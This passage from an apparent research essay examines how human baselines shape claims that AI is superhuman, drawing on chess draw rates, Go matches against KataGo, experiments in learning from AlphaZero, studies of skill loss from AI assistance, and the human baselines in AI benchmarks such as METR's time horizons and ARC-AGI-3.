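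Ratings can take a long time to adjust, so this isn't decisive. Scores are more direct evidence. When two players' ratings averaged 2000 and differed by 200, the favourite's expected score fell by 0.029 points a game in the full data, about what the line implies, but by only 0.006 among pairs who had met in both periods. For those pairs, at least, the results fit a nearly equal gain better than one that shrinks as rating rises.

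### The case for Stockfish 12

The paper suggests that the rise in draws was caused by Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020 that added a neural network. The timing fits, since the draw rate was higher in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 than in any month before the pandemic, and it showed no sign of returning to its old level by the end of 2023. If the increase had come from rusty or cautious players returning to the board, it should have faded. The researchers also found no change in the rules on draws that could explain it. Some elite events adopted formats to discourage draws, but those would have lowered the rate.

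Ranks also barely moved. Players who started at the same level before the pandemic were no more spread out afterwards than usual, as one would expect if most players benefited and no small group pulled ahead.

Engine strength alone is a poor explanation, though. Stockfish 9, 10 and 11 together added about 145 Elo points between February 2018 and January 2020, slightly more than the 130 usually quoted for version 12, yet the draw rate stayed flat. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that players came to trust engines more. Players had still sometimes doubted engines in closed, strategic positions, and the neural network removed most of that doubt, so they could spend their time understanding the recommended move. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on it.

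The draw rate also rose faster than slow learning from an engine would suggest. It reached a new high in November 2020, two months after the new engine's release and before Lichess had installed it. Few people were playing over the board at that time, though, so one month's figure is weak evidence.

The larger difficulty is that the release came in the middle of the pandemic. For eighteen months most players had few tournament games, and many played online instead. If people improved because they practised more at home, results would change in much the same way, and the ratings wouldn't show the improvement for the same reason. The researchers don't have the moves of the games, the openings or any record of who used an engine. They say they can't separate the effect of better engines from other lasting changes in how people prepare and play, including a new attitude to risk or draw offers.

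### Do more draws mean stronger play?

Engines playing against themselves draw more as they get stronger. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports games between copies of Stockfish limited to a set strength. Draws made up 1.1 per cent of games at the lowest setting, 12.8 per cent at a setting of 2000 and 16.2 per cent at 2500. This makes sense because a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake, and better players make fewer mistakes.

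People rated 2000 drew 30 per cent of their games against each other before the pandemic, more than twice the engine's rate. The engine's settings don't correspond exactly to human ratings, but the difference is large. This is likely in part because people can agree to a draw while either side could still win. A high draw rate therefore doesn't necessarily indicate strong play, since even beginners could draw every game by agreement.

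If players in one game out of every 25 settled for a draw where they would once have played on to a win or a loss, that alone would raise the draw rate by four percentage points.

A change of attitude would even produce the pattern in the fitted line. Suppose nobody improved, but players at every level became a little more willing to draw, and the draw rate rose by three percentage points. The rate between two players rated 1700 would go from 27 to 30 per cent, the old rate for players rated 2000, so they would seem to have gained 300 rating points. The rate between two players rated 2200 would go from 35 to 38 per cent, and they would seem to have gained about 60.

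The line also predicts most of the change in White's and Black's wins, which is evidence for a real improvement, but those changes are also ambiguous. In games with an average rating of 2000 and a 200-point gap, the favourite's wins fell by 5.2 percentage points, while draws rose by 4.7 and the favourite's losses by only 0.5. Almost all the new draws came from games that the favourite would previously have won. The weaker players may have been defending better, or the favourites may have been taking fewer risks.

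A third possibility is that players prepare with engines, since games that follow an engine's top recommendations often end in draws. Engines would then be affecting results, but mostly through the moves players memorize.

The evidence for the rise in draws is strong, and a shared improvement among club players could reasonably explain part of it. I would not rely much on the 144-point figure. Grading the moves of the same pairs of players before and after the pandemic would be a much better test, and many of the game records should still exist.

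### Why Go results leave no such trace

Go has almost no draws. White's compensation for moving second normally includes half a point, so the final scores can't be equal. A few rare repeating positions can leave a game without a winner. *Sin Chin-seo's track record*, posted by Fairbairn, covers Shin Jin-seo's official games from 2012 to May 2022, which add up to 613 wins, 183 losses and 2 games without a winner.

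When a game can only be won or lost, a player's expected score is the chance of winning. If both players improve equally, that chance stays the same, and nothing else in the result can show the improvement. Evidence of a shared improvement in Go therefore has to come from grading the moves.

Shin won 75 per cent of his games in 2016 and 86 per cent from 2020 to May 2022. By the Elo formula, his lead over his average opponent grew from about 194 points to about 315. He was 16 in 2016, so much of this gain came from growing up. The results show that he gained about 120 points on the people he played, or more if they were stronger opponents than before. Because we can't tell from them how much the other players had improved, we can't tell how far the top level of human play rose.

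A shared improvement might raise White's win rate. If White starts ahead with a komi of 7.5, as engine evaluations indicate, better players should convert that lead into wins more often. But the increase would be small, and a change in opening fashion could also cause it.

### An opponent that stays the same

Anna and Ben lack an opponent whose strength has stayed the same. A saved computer program can be that opponent, because it will be just as strong years later if it runs with the same settings on the same hardware. If the best professionals win 10 per cent of their games against it in one year and 40 per cent ten years later, they have got better at beating it, regardless of their ratings.

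The programs are now so strong that a player could improve a great deal and still lose every even game against them. A handicap of two or three extra stones solves this, because a top professional then wins some games and loses others, so the score can move in either direction.

No usable series of this kind seems to exist. The best single result is Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026, but there is no earlier official match to compare it with. His win in the second game was the first by any professional in an official game against KataGo, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

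The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that professionals regularly play unofficial games on a Go server against FineArt, another very strong program, with a two-stone handicap. He estimated that FineArt wins about 90 per cent of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. This estimate may not be directly comparable with Shin's two wins out of three.

| | Professionals against FineArt | Shin against KataGo |
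|---|---|---|
| Date | Not recorded in the estimate | July 2026 |
| Head start | Two stones, about 18 points | Two stones, about 18 points |
| Human's time | One minute a move | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move |
| Program's time | One minute a move | 20 seconds a move, none during Shin's turns |
| Stakes | Casual | Prize money and a car |
| Human wins | About 10% | 2 of 3 |

If Shin's true chance had been 10 per cent in each game, he would have won at least two of three only about 3 per cent of the time. So something was different, but because almost everything was, a difference in the player is only one possible explanation. Three games are also very few, and two wins out of three are statistically compatible with any true chance from about 9 to 99 per cent.

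Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the stones and the extra time as intended to give both sides roughly equal chances. A close result therefore mainly shows that the organisers judged the handicap well.

The difficulty of winning with a two-stone handicap also depends on the program. An engine that considers only its chance of winning may play aimlessly when it starts far behind, because it rates every move as almost certain to lose. KataGo also plays to improve its score in points, and its developer reports in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that this makes it much better at handicap games than programs trained in the style of AlphaZero. It also has a handicap mode, in which it assumes that the opponent can't calculate as deeply and sets more traps. Morse thinks the organisers had turned this mode off for Shin's match.

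The margin in points gives more information than a win or a loss. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead. He won by 11.5, so he lost only 7 points to KataGo during the game, compared with about 14 in the second. The first game has no such figure because he resigned after 245 moves (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). These losses are hard to interpret, since Morse believes that Shin gave up some of the points on purpose to reach simpler positions that he was sure of winning.

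### Learning to beat one program

A fixed opponent also has a weakness, because people can learn its habits. In February 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged. His results against KataGo improved enormously, though he presumably didn't get better at Go in general. The company FAR AI had found the blind spot with a program that played more than a million games against KataGo. Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that an intermediate amateur could learn the method.

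KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says the trick no longer works. But the retrained program is a different opponent, so anyone running a long series would have to keep the old version and throw out games won by known tricks, or use several saved programs with different weaknesses.

Shin didn't use that trick, but he used what he knew about KataGo. In the second game he chose a very long joseki, known as the flying knife, which fills a large part of the board early and leaves less room for the program to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo predicted that Shin would make mistakes in the complicated positions, but he had already memorised the answers from KataGo itself. This is sound strategy for a player with a head start, but it would be worth less in an even game against a person, so a better handicap score may overstate how much a player has improved at ordinary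 Go.

The sponsors hope to hold the match every year, which could have produced the missing series if the conditions stayed the same. But they also plan to make KataGo stronger each time, perhaps by letting it think during the human's turn or by switching on the handicap mode. Shin said after the match that he would like harder conditions too, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). Harder conditions will make for better contests, but a result from 2028 won't be comparable with the one from 2026 unless part of the match repeats the old conditions.

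Three games a year would be too few anyway. It takes about 200 games in each period to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a 10 per cent chance of winning from a 20 per cent chance, a difference of about 140 Elo points. There might be enough casual games on Go servers, but they would be usable only if someone had recorded the dates and the exact version of the program.

Even a perfect series would start too late to measure a baseline from before AI. In 2013 Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap to beat the veteran professional Yoshio Ishida, so before AlphaGo no program could have given a top player a two-stone handicap. The top players of that time are now older and have spent years studying with engines. The comparison is slightly easier in chess, because the version of Fritz that beat Kramnik in 2006 was a commercial program. A copy on similar hardware could play today's champions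 without a handicap, and their score could be compared with Kramnik's two points out of six.

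## Experiments in learning from AI, and cases where unaided skill fell

Game records and ratings cover thousands of players, but they rarely show what anyone studied. An experiment can control what people see and test them before and after, so it can check directly whether they can learn ideas that only a machine had used. In the experiment closest to the top of human skill, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people don't seem to use, then tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters.

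### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network generates candidate moves and estimates who is winning, and its search then selects one line of play over the others. The researchers wanted to know what the selected line had that the others lacked.

Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that gives a higher total for the preferred line (z⁺) than for the rejected line (z⁻) at every step t:

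v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. To keep each idea simple, the method favours a v with most of its entries at zero. Schut and colleagues call the resulting v a *concept*. They checked the method on themes chess players already have names for. When they pushed the network's numbers towards the v for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme.

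Most concepts were useless for teaching because strong players already knew them or they applied to only one position. To find less familiar ones, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then trained an early version of the program, which rarely found a concept's moves, on examples of that concept and checked whether it did better on new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Finally, they dropped concepts that patterns from human games could reproduce just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could. Fewer than 2 per cent of the concepts passed both tests.

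The last filter shows only that an idea is rare in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may know an idea but seldom play it, or know its parts but not the combination. In one of the puzzles, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster who was given the puzzle played it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but the quiet queen sacrifice that follows is much less so.

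### Four grandmasters, before and after

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's move and main continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The players never learned which puzzles shared a concept.

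The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives each player's score without the player's name.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
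| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. But nearly half of the extra solutions came from the first player. The other three together rose from 33 to 49 per cent, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small, because whole-number changes that fit those counts would have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the article suggests.

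The larger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves without having learned the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that top players look for such moves anyway. They did include a control when they tested programs. An early version of AlphaZero trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less than one trained on examples of the concept. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

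The scoring could also have hidden some learning. In the final test, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another. The researchers suspect the players fell back on familiar strategies.

Four people are enough to show that something is possible, and these four were close to the limit of human skill, so the experiment is more relevant to a crossing date than most of the evidence from average professionals. It suggests that the best players can likely learn at least some of a superhuman program's ideas from examples, without any explanation in words. The study included no later test of memory and no games, so it doesn't show that the players became stronger. All the differences between the two versions of AlphaZero were together worth only 75 Elo points in play between programs, so three or four of these ideas would probably add little to a grandmaster's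 results. That would fit the lack of any visible improvement among the top 20 after AlphaZero.

Weaker players may not be able to learn this way at all. Barthelemy models the chance that a player finds the better of two moves as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference between the moves in centipawns and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, set at about 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If the best move is 50 centipawns better at each step, an expert has about a 95 per cent chance of following an engine's line correctly for eight half-moves (0.993⁸). A beginner has about a 2 per cent chance (0.622⁸). These are calculations from assumed values and not results from a test of people, but they suggest why a bare list of engine moves could teach a grandmaster more than a club player.

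### Whether a machine's solution lasts

A new idea lastingly improves the best human performance only if people pass it on. Two experiments tested this with volunteers recruited online. In the puzzles they used, people often lose points by avoiding moves that bring an immediate loss but lead to larger rewards later.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, 177 people chose paths through small networks in which each step won or lost points. They played in chains of eight, where each player watched the previous player's path and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. The researchers ran 1,600 chains, and in half of them an algorithm took the second position. They designed the algorithm to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, but tuned it to score about as well as a person.

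On networks where the human habit was harmful, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the same place in all-human chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later people had none. People also copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human whose path had scored equally well. They didn't know whether a path came from a human or the algorithm, so they probably disliked the moves that lost points rather than the algorithm.

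The later experiment had a different outcome. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, put 1,155 people into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on, which opened the way to seven rewards of 400:

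3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A player who avoided every loss could make at most 2,000. The machines trained on 1,000 networks and found the better strategy, which none of the 195 people in the first generation found.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and practised on four networks. They then had to solve new networks, so they could not just copy a path. In nine of the 15 groups that began with machines, at least one person in every later generation used the better strategy. The other six groups picked it up and then lost it. Only one of the 15 all-human groups ever found it. In the groups that began with machines, between 30 and 50 per cent of later players could describe the strategy in writing. These groups' average lead over the all-human groups shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of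 learners to 229 in the last, so some of the knowledge was still being lost.

The two experiments differ in several ways, and any of them could explain the different results. In the 2025 experiment, the machines were far better than people, the learners could see who scored well, and they practised a general rule several times. In the 2022 experiment, the learners saw one path once, from a player of ordinary strength. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the machines' strategy lasted when learners copied the best scorer and disappeared when they copied someone at random.

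The researchers conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people are unlikely to find it on their own, can learn it, and can see that it works. They had designed the task to meet these conditions. In pilot versions, people found the easier strategies without help and could not pass on the ones that needed long, exact sequences. The experiment therefore shows that lasting transfer can happen, but it does not show how often real discoveries meet the conditions. The openings that Go professionals took up after 2017 seem to meet them.

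### When the machine does the work

The clearest report of people getting worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this help after they had got used to it.

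The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

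Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study was not randomised. The review notes that the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could have produced the fall, and it found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to AI assistance, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

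Starting with AI does not necessarily harm trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work. But they studied only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that the way people practise matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with ordinary access to ChatGPT got grades 48 per cent higher in practice than students without it, but 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints. Their practice grades rose too, and their exam grades did not fall. Yao's explanation is that AI can either replace the learner's effort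 or support it, and that practice grades rise in both cases.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than a control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. AI may have similarly uneven effects on game players.

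Yao's own data cover 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred it from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who had not appeared in the major contests that ban AI, those who showed more of these habits gained about 18 fewer rating points. Among those who had, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because a programmer who gets better will also solve more problems at the first attempt. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some ratings may reflect help from AI.

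Trials of AI tutors in 2026 show that access alone doesn't determine how students perform. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone when teachers used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared sections of the same course at a large US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. When instructors at 19 universities designed the AI tools for their own classes, scores on exams that prohibited AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

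### Playing without the machine

Chess and Go differ from colonoscopy because their rules ban AI help during competitive games. A professional who relies on an engine at home still has to find the moves alone in the next game. The doctors used AI during their real work, so they had less reason to keep up the skill it was substituting for. Yao makes a similar point about chess computers, which left the player to choose every move.

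A ban on AI during the test isn't enough, though, because the mathematics students also took an exam without AI, and those who had studied with ordinary ChatGPT did worse. Professional players probably avoid this decline because they play unaided all year and their income depends on the results. If a way of studying doesn't help, they find out within weeks. No study described here has tested this by giving two groups the same engine and requiring only one to compete without it, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

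In work where AI is always available, people's unaided skill could fall, and a concurrent baseline would fall with it. Go professionals played the engine-graded games without help, so the measured improvement is net of any skill they lost by relying on engines, at least in the part of the game that researchers graded.

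## Whether the baseline should date from before or after AI

People's unaided skill has risen in some fields since AI arrived and may have fallen in others. Anyone who compares a machine with humans therefore has to choose which humans to use as the baseline, and there are at least five reasonable choices.

| Baseline | Example from Go | Useful for finding out |
|---|---|---|
| People before AI | Lee Sedol in March 2016 | When machines overtook the people then living |
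| People today, unaided but taught by AI | Shin Jin-seo in 2026 | How far machines are from anyone alive |
| The best performance ever recorded | The strongest play by anyone so far | Whether a machine has beaten everything people have done |
| What a person could reach with full training | Possibly nobody yet | How wide human ability is |
| People using the tools | Shin with KataGo running beside the board | Whether a person still adds anything to the machine |

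The argument for a baseline from before AI is that the AI has not influenced the human skill it is compared with. Lee Sedol, for example, had learned nothing from AlphaGo when they played in 2016. The result of the comparison also stays the same over time, because what Go players learn later can't change who was stronger then.

A hospital choosing between a program and its own doctors needs a baseline from doctors working today. A baseline from 2015 is of little use to it, whether doctors have become better or worse since.

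A baseline set at the best performance ever recorded can't fall, and it doesn't depend on who competes in a particular year. It suits the claim that a machine has done something no person has.

Comparing machines with what people could do with full training is fairer, because developers can train a machine for as long as it keeps improving, while people get whatever teachers and books their time and country offer. This baseline also comes closest to the everyday meaning of "superhuman", which is beyond what a human can do. But nobody can observe it, since a record shows only that people can do at least that well.

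For most paid work, where no rule forbids AI, the natural baseline is people using AI tools. But these people can always copy the AI's answer, so the AI alone can outperform them only if they overrule it when it is right. The date to look for is therefore when people no longer improve on the AI's results.

Learning from AI doesn't always change the crossing date. If each year's best machine plays that year's best person, only what people learned from AI before the crossing can delay it. Go players had learned very little from AI by then, but chess players may have learned more. What people learn after the crossing only narrows the machine's lead.

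### How AI Impacts chose its ceilings

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long machines took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks. For chess, it uses a range from 800 Elo, for a beginner, to the record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. It adds that the record is probably higher than it would have been without chess AI, because top players can learn from it.

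This is plausible, but the footnote doesn't support it. The footnote cites a June 2019 newspaper article about Carlsen's admiration for AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced more than three years after he set the record in 2014. Any computer help he had then came from older engines.

Carlsen's record rating came 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so it would be a strange standard for a machine of 1997. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006 and avoids this problem by checking that date against two human records. Rybka's rating of 2902 was higher than both Kasparov's 2851, the record at the time, and Carlsen's later 2882. But Kasparov had reached 2851 in 1999 and retired in 2005, so even the older record wasn't a concurrent baseline. Rybka's rating also comes from a Swedish list of chess computers and the human ratings from FIDE, so a lead of 20 points over Carlsen doesn't mean much.

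For Go, Grace uses the top-ranked player of the day, Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in May 2017. Three games were too few to settle who was stronger, so she adds a second step. In October 2017 DeepMind reported a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363 points

To match the new version, Ke would have had to be 363 points stronger than the May version, which would make him likely to win 89 per cent of his games against it. A player that strong would lose all three games of a match about once in 750 matches. This assumes that a gap measured between two programs also holds in games against people. That may not be quite true, but the conclusion would stand even if the gap were considerably smaller.

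Grace does not adjust for what Ke had learned from AI. She hardly needs to for this date, because professionals had been able to use Leela for only about three months.

In draughts, the human baseline can depend heavily on one person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates superhuman play to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. However, it says only that Chinook seems to have been close to as good as the best player. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who was far stronger than any rival. If Tinsley had given up the game a few years earlier, a concurrent baseline would have been much lower, and Chinook might have crossed it sooner. If "superhuman" means stronger than the best player ever, the 1994 draws don't show that Chinook was superhuman.

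In 2007 researchers worked out how either side in checkers can guarantee a draw from the starting position. No person, however well trained or equipped, can beat a program that plays this solution, so whether a human could still win doesn't depend on which of the five baselines is used. Nobody has found such a solution for chess or Go.

In image classification, the best human performance depends on training. AI Impacts (2020) reports that programs took three years to get from the level of untrained people to that of trained people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, treats a reported human error rate of 5.1 per cent as average, about twice that rate as beginner level, and half of it as superhuman. Machines reached the average in 2015 and the superhuman mark in 2017. The superhuman mark is a round fraction of the average error rather than an actual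 person's score, so reaching it doesn't show that a machine had passed the best human.

The same project found that developers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. This makes it hard to tell when the programs passed a beginner or an average player, so the lower end of a human range can be as uncertain as the top.

### What Grace and Alexander used the ranges for

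AI Impacts collected these ranges to test an argument about the speed of AI progress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on any scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, an AI that reaches the level of the least able person should pass the most able one very soon afterwards. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out and rejects a version of this argument based on the similarity of human brains.

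AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence against the idea that AI crosses the range of human skill quickly. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a program needed only two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions to above the best one. AI Impacts guesses that the distance from a beginner to a champion is at least four times as great, so crossing the whole range would take a decade or more.

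It also explains why similar brains can perform so differently. Removing a random part from a machine often makes it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander had agreed with Yudkowsky. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he recalls that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the greatest players, then describes Grace's data, which suggest slower progress. After trying several explanations, Alexander leans towards the idea that human ability varies enormously, perhaps by as much as the difference between an ordinary person and a mouse. If so, AI that improves steadily would also take a long time to cross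 the human range in areas like scientific planning.

Alexander's six months and Grace's decades are compatible because Alexander's Go example starts with professionals, while Grace's ranges start with beginners. In chess, AI Impacts cites 2200 as professional level, which is 682 points below Carlsen's record. That is about a third of the 2,082 points between a beginner and that record.

The beginner is a questionable starting point for this argument because Yudkowsky's claim is about differences between people's minds, and most of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes from practice. Testing the claim would require comparing the least and most talented people after equally thorough training, and their ratings must span a much narrower range than 800 to 2882. AI Impacts partly concedes this when it says that general intelligence may behave differently from board games because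 it depends less on training. It also says that human variation alone implies little about the pace of AI.

In the dispute over how fast machines cross the human range, it makes almost no difference whether the top of the range dates from before or after AI. Kasparov's and Carlsen's record ratings differ by 31 points, which is 1.5 per cent of the chess range. The choice of where to set the bottom of the range matters more.

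### Problems with each choice

Critics can object that a fixed baseline treats the skill people happened to have at one date as the limit of human ability. Go professionals cut the losses from their opening moves by almost a third within three years of getting a strong program. They must have been capable of better openings in 2016 and lacked only a strong enough program to learn from. Lee's defeat therefore did not show that such play was beyond people, at least in the opening.

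That is a good reason not to read a fixed baseline as a limit. The historical claim still holds, because AlphaGo did beat one of the strongest players then alive. A later baseline is just as accidental, since how well Shin plays in 2026 depends on which programs developers chose to release and how many Korean children took up Go twenty years ago.

Another problem with a concurrent baseline is that a program can help raise the human standard it is measured against. Suppose two companies build equally strong programs. One publishes its program, and within two years people have learned enough from it to match it, while the other keeps its program private and people never catch up. Under a concurrent baseline, only the second program stays superhuman, even though the two play equally well and a company's release policy shouldn't affect how strong its program is judged to be.

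This matters less if the question is how far machines are ahead of anyone alive today. Once people have learned to play as well as the published program, the program really has lost its lead over them.

A baseline from after AI's arrival is harder to accept when people may have become worse at the task. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI arrived. A program with a steady rate of 25 per cent would have gone from worse than the doctors to better without improving. A report that gave only the later figure would hide this, and the earlier figure is easy to include.

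A "before AI" baseline is also hard to date where weak machines were already teaching people. In chess, the last year free of that influence is 1976, just before home computers went on sale. But champions kept improving after that without much help from engines, and a 1976 baseline would leave out some of that progress. The ideal baseline is the level people would have reached by 2006 if chess computers had never existed, which nobody can observe.

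Using a different baseline date for each group of players may be the best compromise. A chess baseline from about 1990 is nearly free of machine influence as a measure of the best human play, because top players had gained little from machines by then, but it isn't free of that influence for club players.

### The humans in current AI tests

Unlike chess and Go games, most work leaves no record that researchers could grade later, and people who work without AI are getting harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, began an experiment in August 2025 that randomly allowed or forbade AI on software developers' own tasks. In a survey, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

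A baseline of programmers working without AI may soon cover only the people and tasks that benefit least from it. Testers who want a fixed baseline have to collect it before people adopt AI tools.

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, also depends on people. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR got many of the human times. Reviewers had recordings of participants' screens and voices, and they removed attempts that used forbidden AI tools. After this and other checks, 286 successful attempts remained out of about 460.

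METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the participants as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who didn't know the projects beforehand. One of the method's developers says in a post for METR (2026) that top engineers would be faster than these participants, and that averaging the times differently would lengthen them by about 25 per cent. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum writer estimated that using a baseline of people twice as good at the longest tasks would move the date of human-level performance from early to late 2026.

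The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes its human baseline from members of the public, who play small puzzle games with no instructions. Ten people tried each game once, without preparation or outside tools. The baseline for each level is roughly the number of moves taken by the middle performer among those who finished it, so a machine can match the baseline on every level and still need more moves than the best tester. Because the games are new, nobody can have learned to play them from an AI, as people can with chess and Go, though testers may have picked up general problem-solving habits from AI.

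Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A machine's score would be the percentage of them it beats. They don't require it to beat the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Suppose ten equally skilled people take a test on which luck changes scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest scorer will on average be nearly 8 points above their true level. With a hundred people, the gap would be about 13 points, so a record can rise just because more people try.

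Burnell and colleagues also want people to have the same tools as the AI system. That seems fair for a calculator or a search engine. But they note that some AI systems can call on other AI systems, and people who could do the same would no longer be an unaided baseline.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design experiments in AI research. Twenty-four human experts tried eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the baseline. The experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results without AI, while an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the code for them and for the models under test. Jaffe and Sherburn date the baseline by the release of Opus 4.8. That date makes it unusually clear which tools were used, but it doesn't show how much the experts had already learned from AI.

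The strongest model, Opus 5.5, beat this baseline, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing time on average (a ratio of 2.3, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the baseline used only about three experts per task, so it is far from the best that people can do. Against experts who needed half as much computing time, the ratio would fall to about 1.15, and the confidence interval would include 1, which means no lead.

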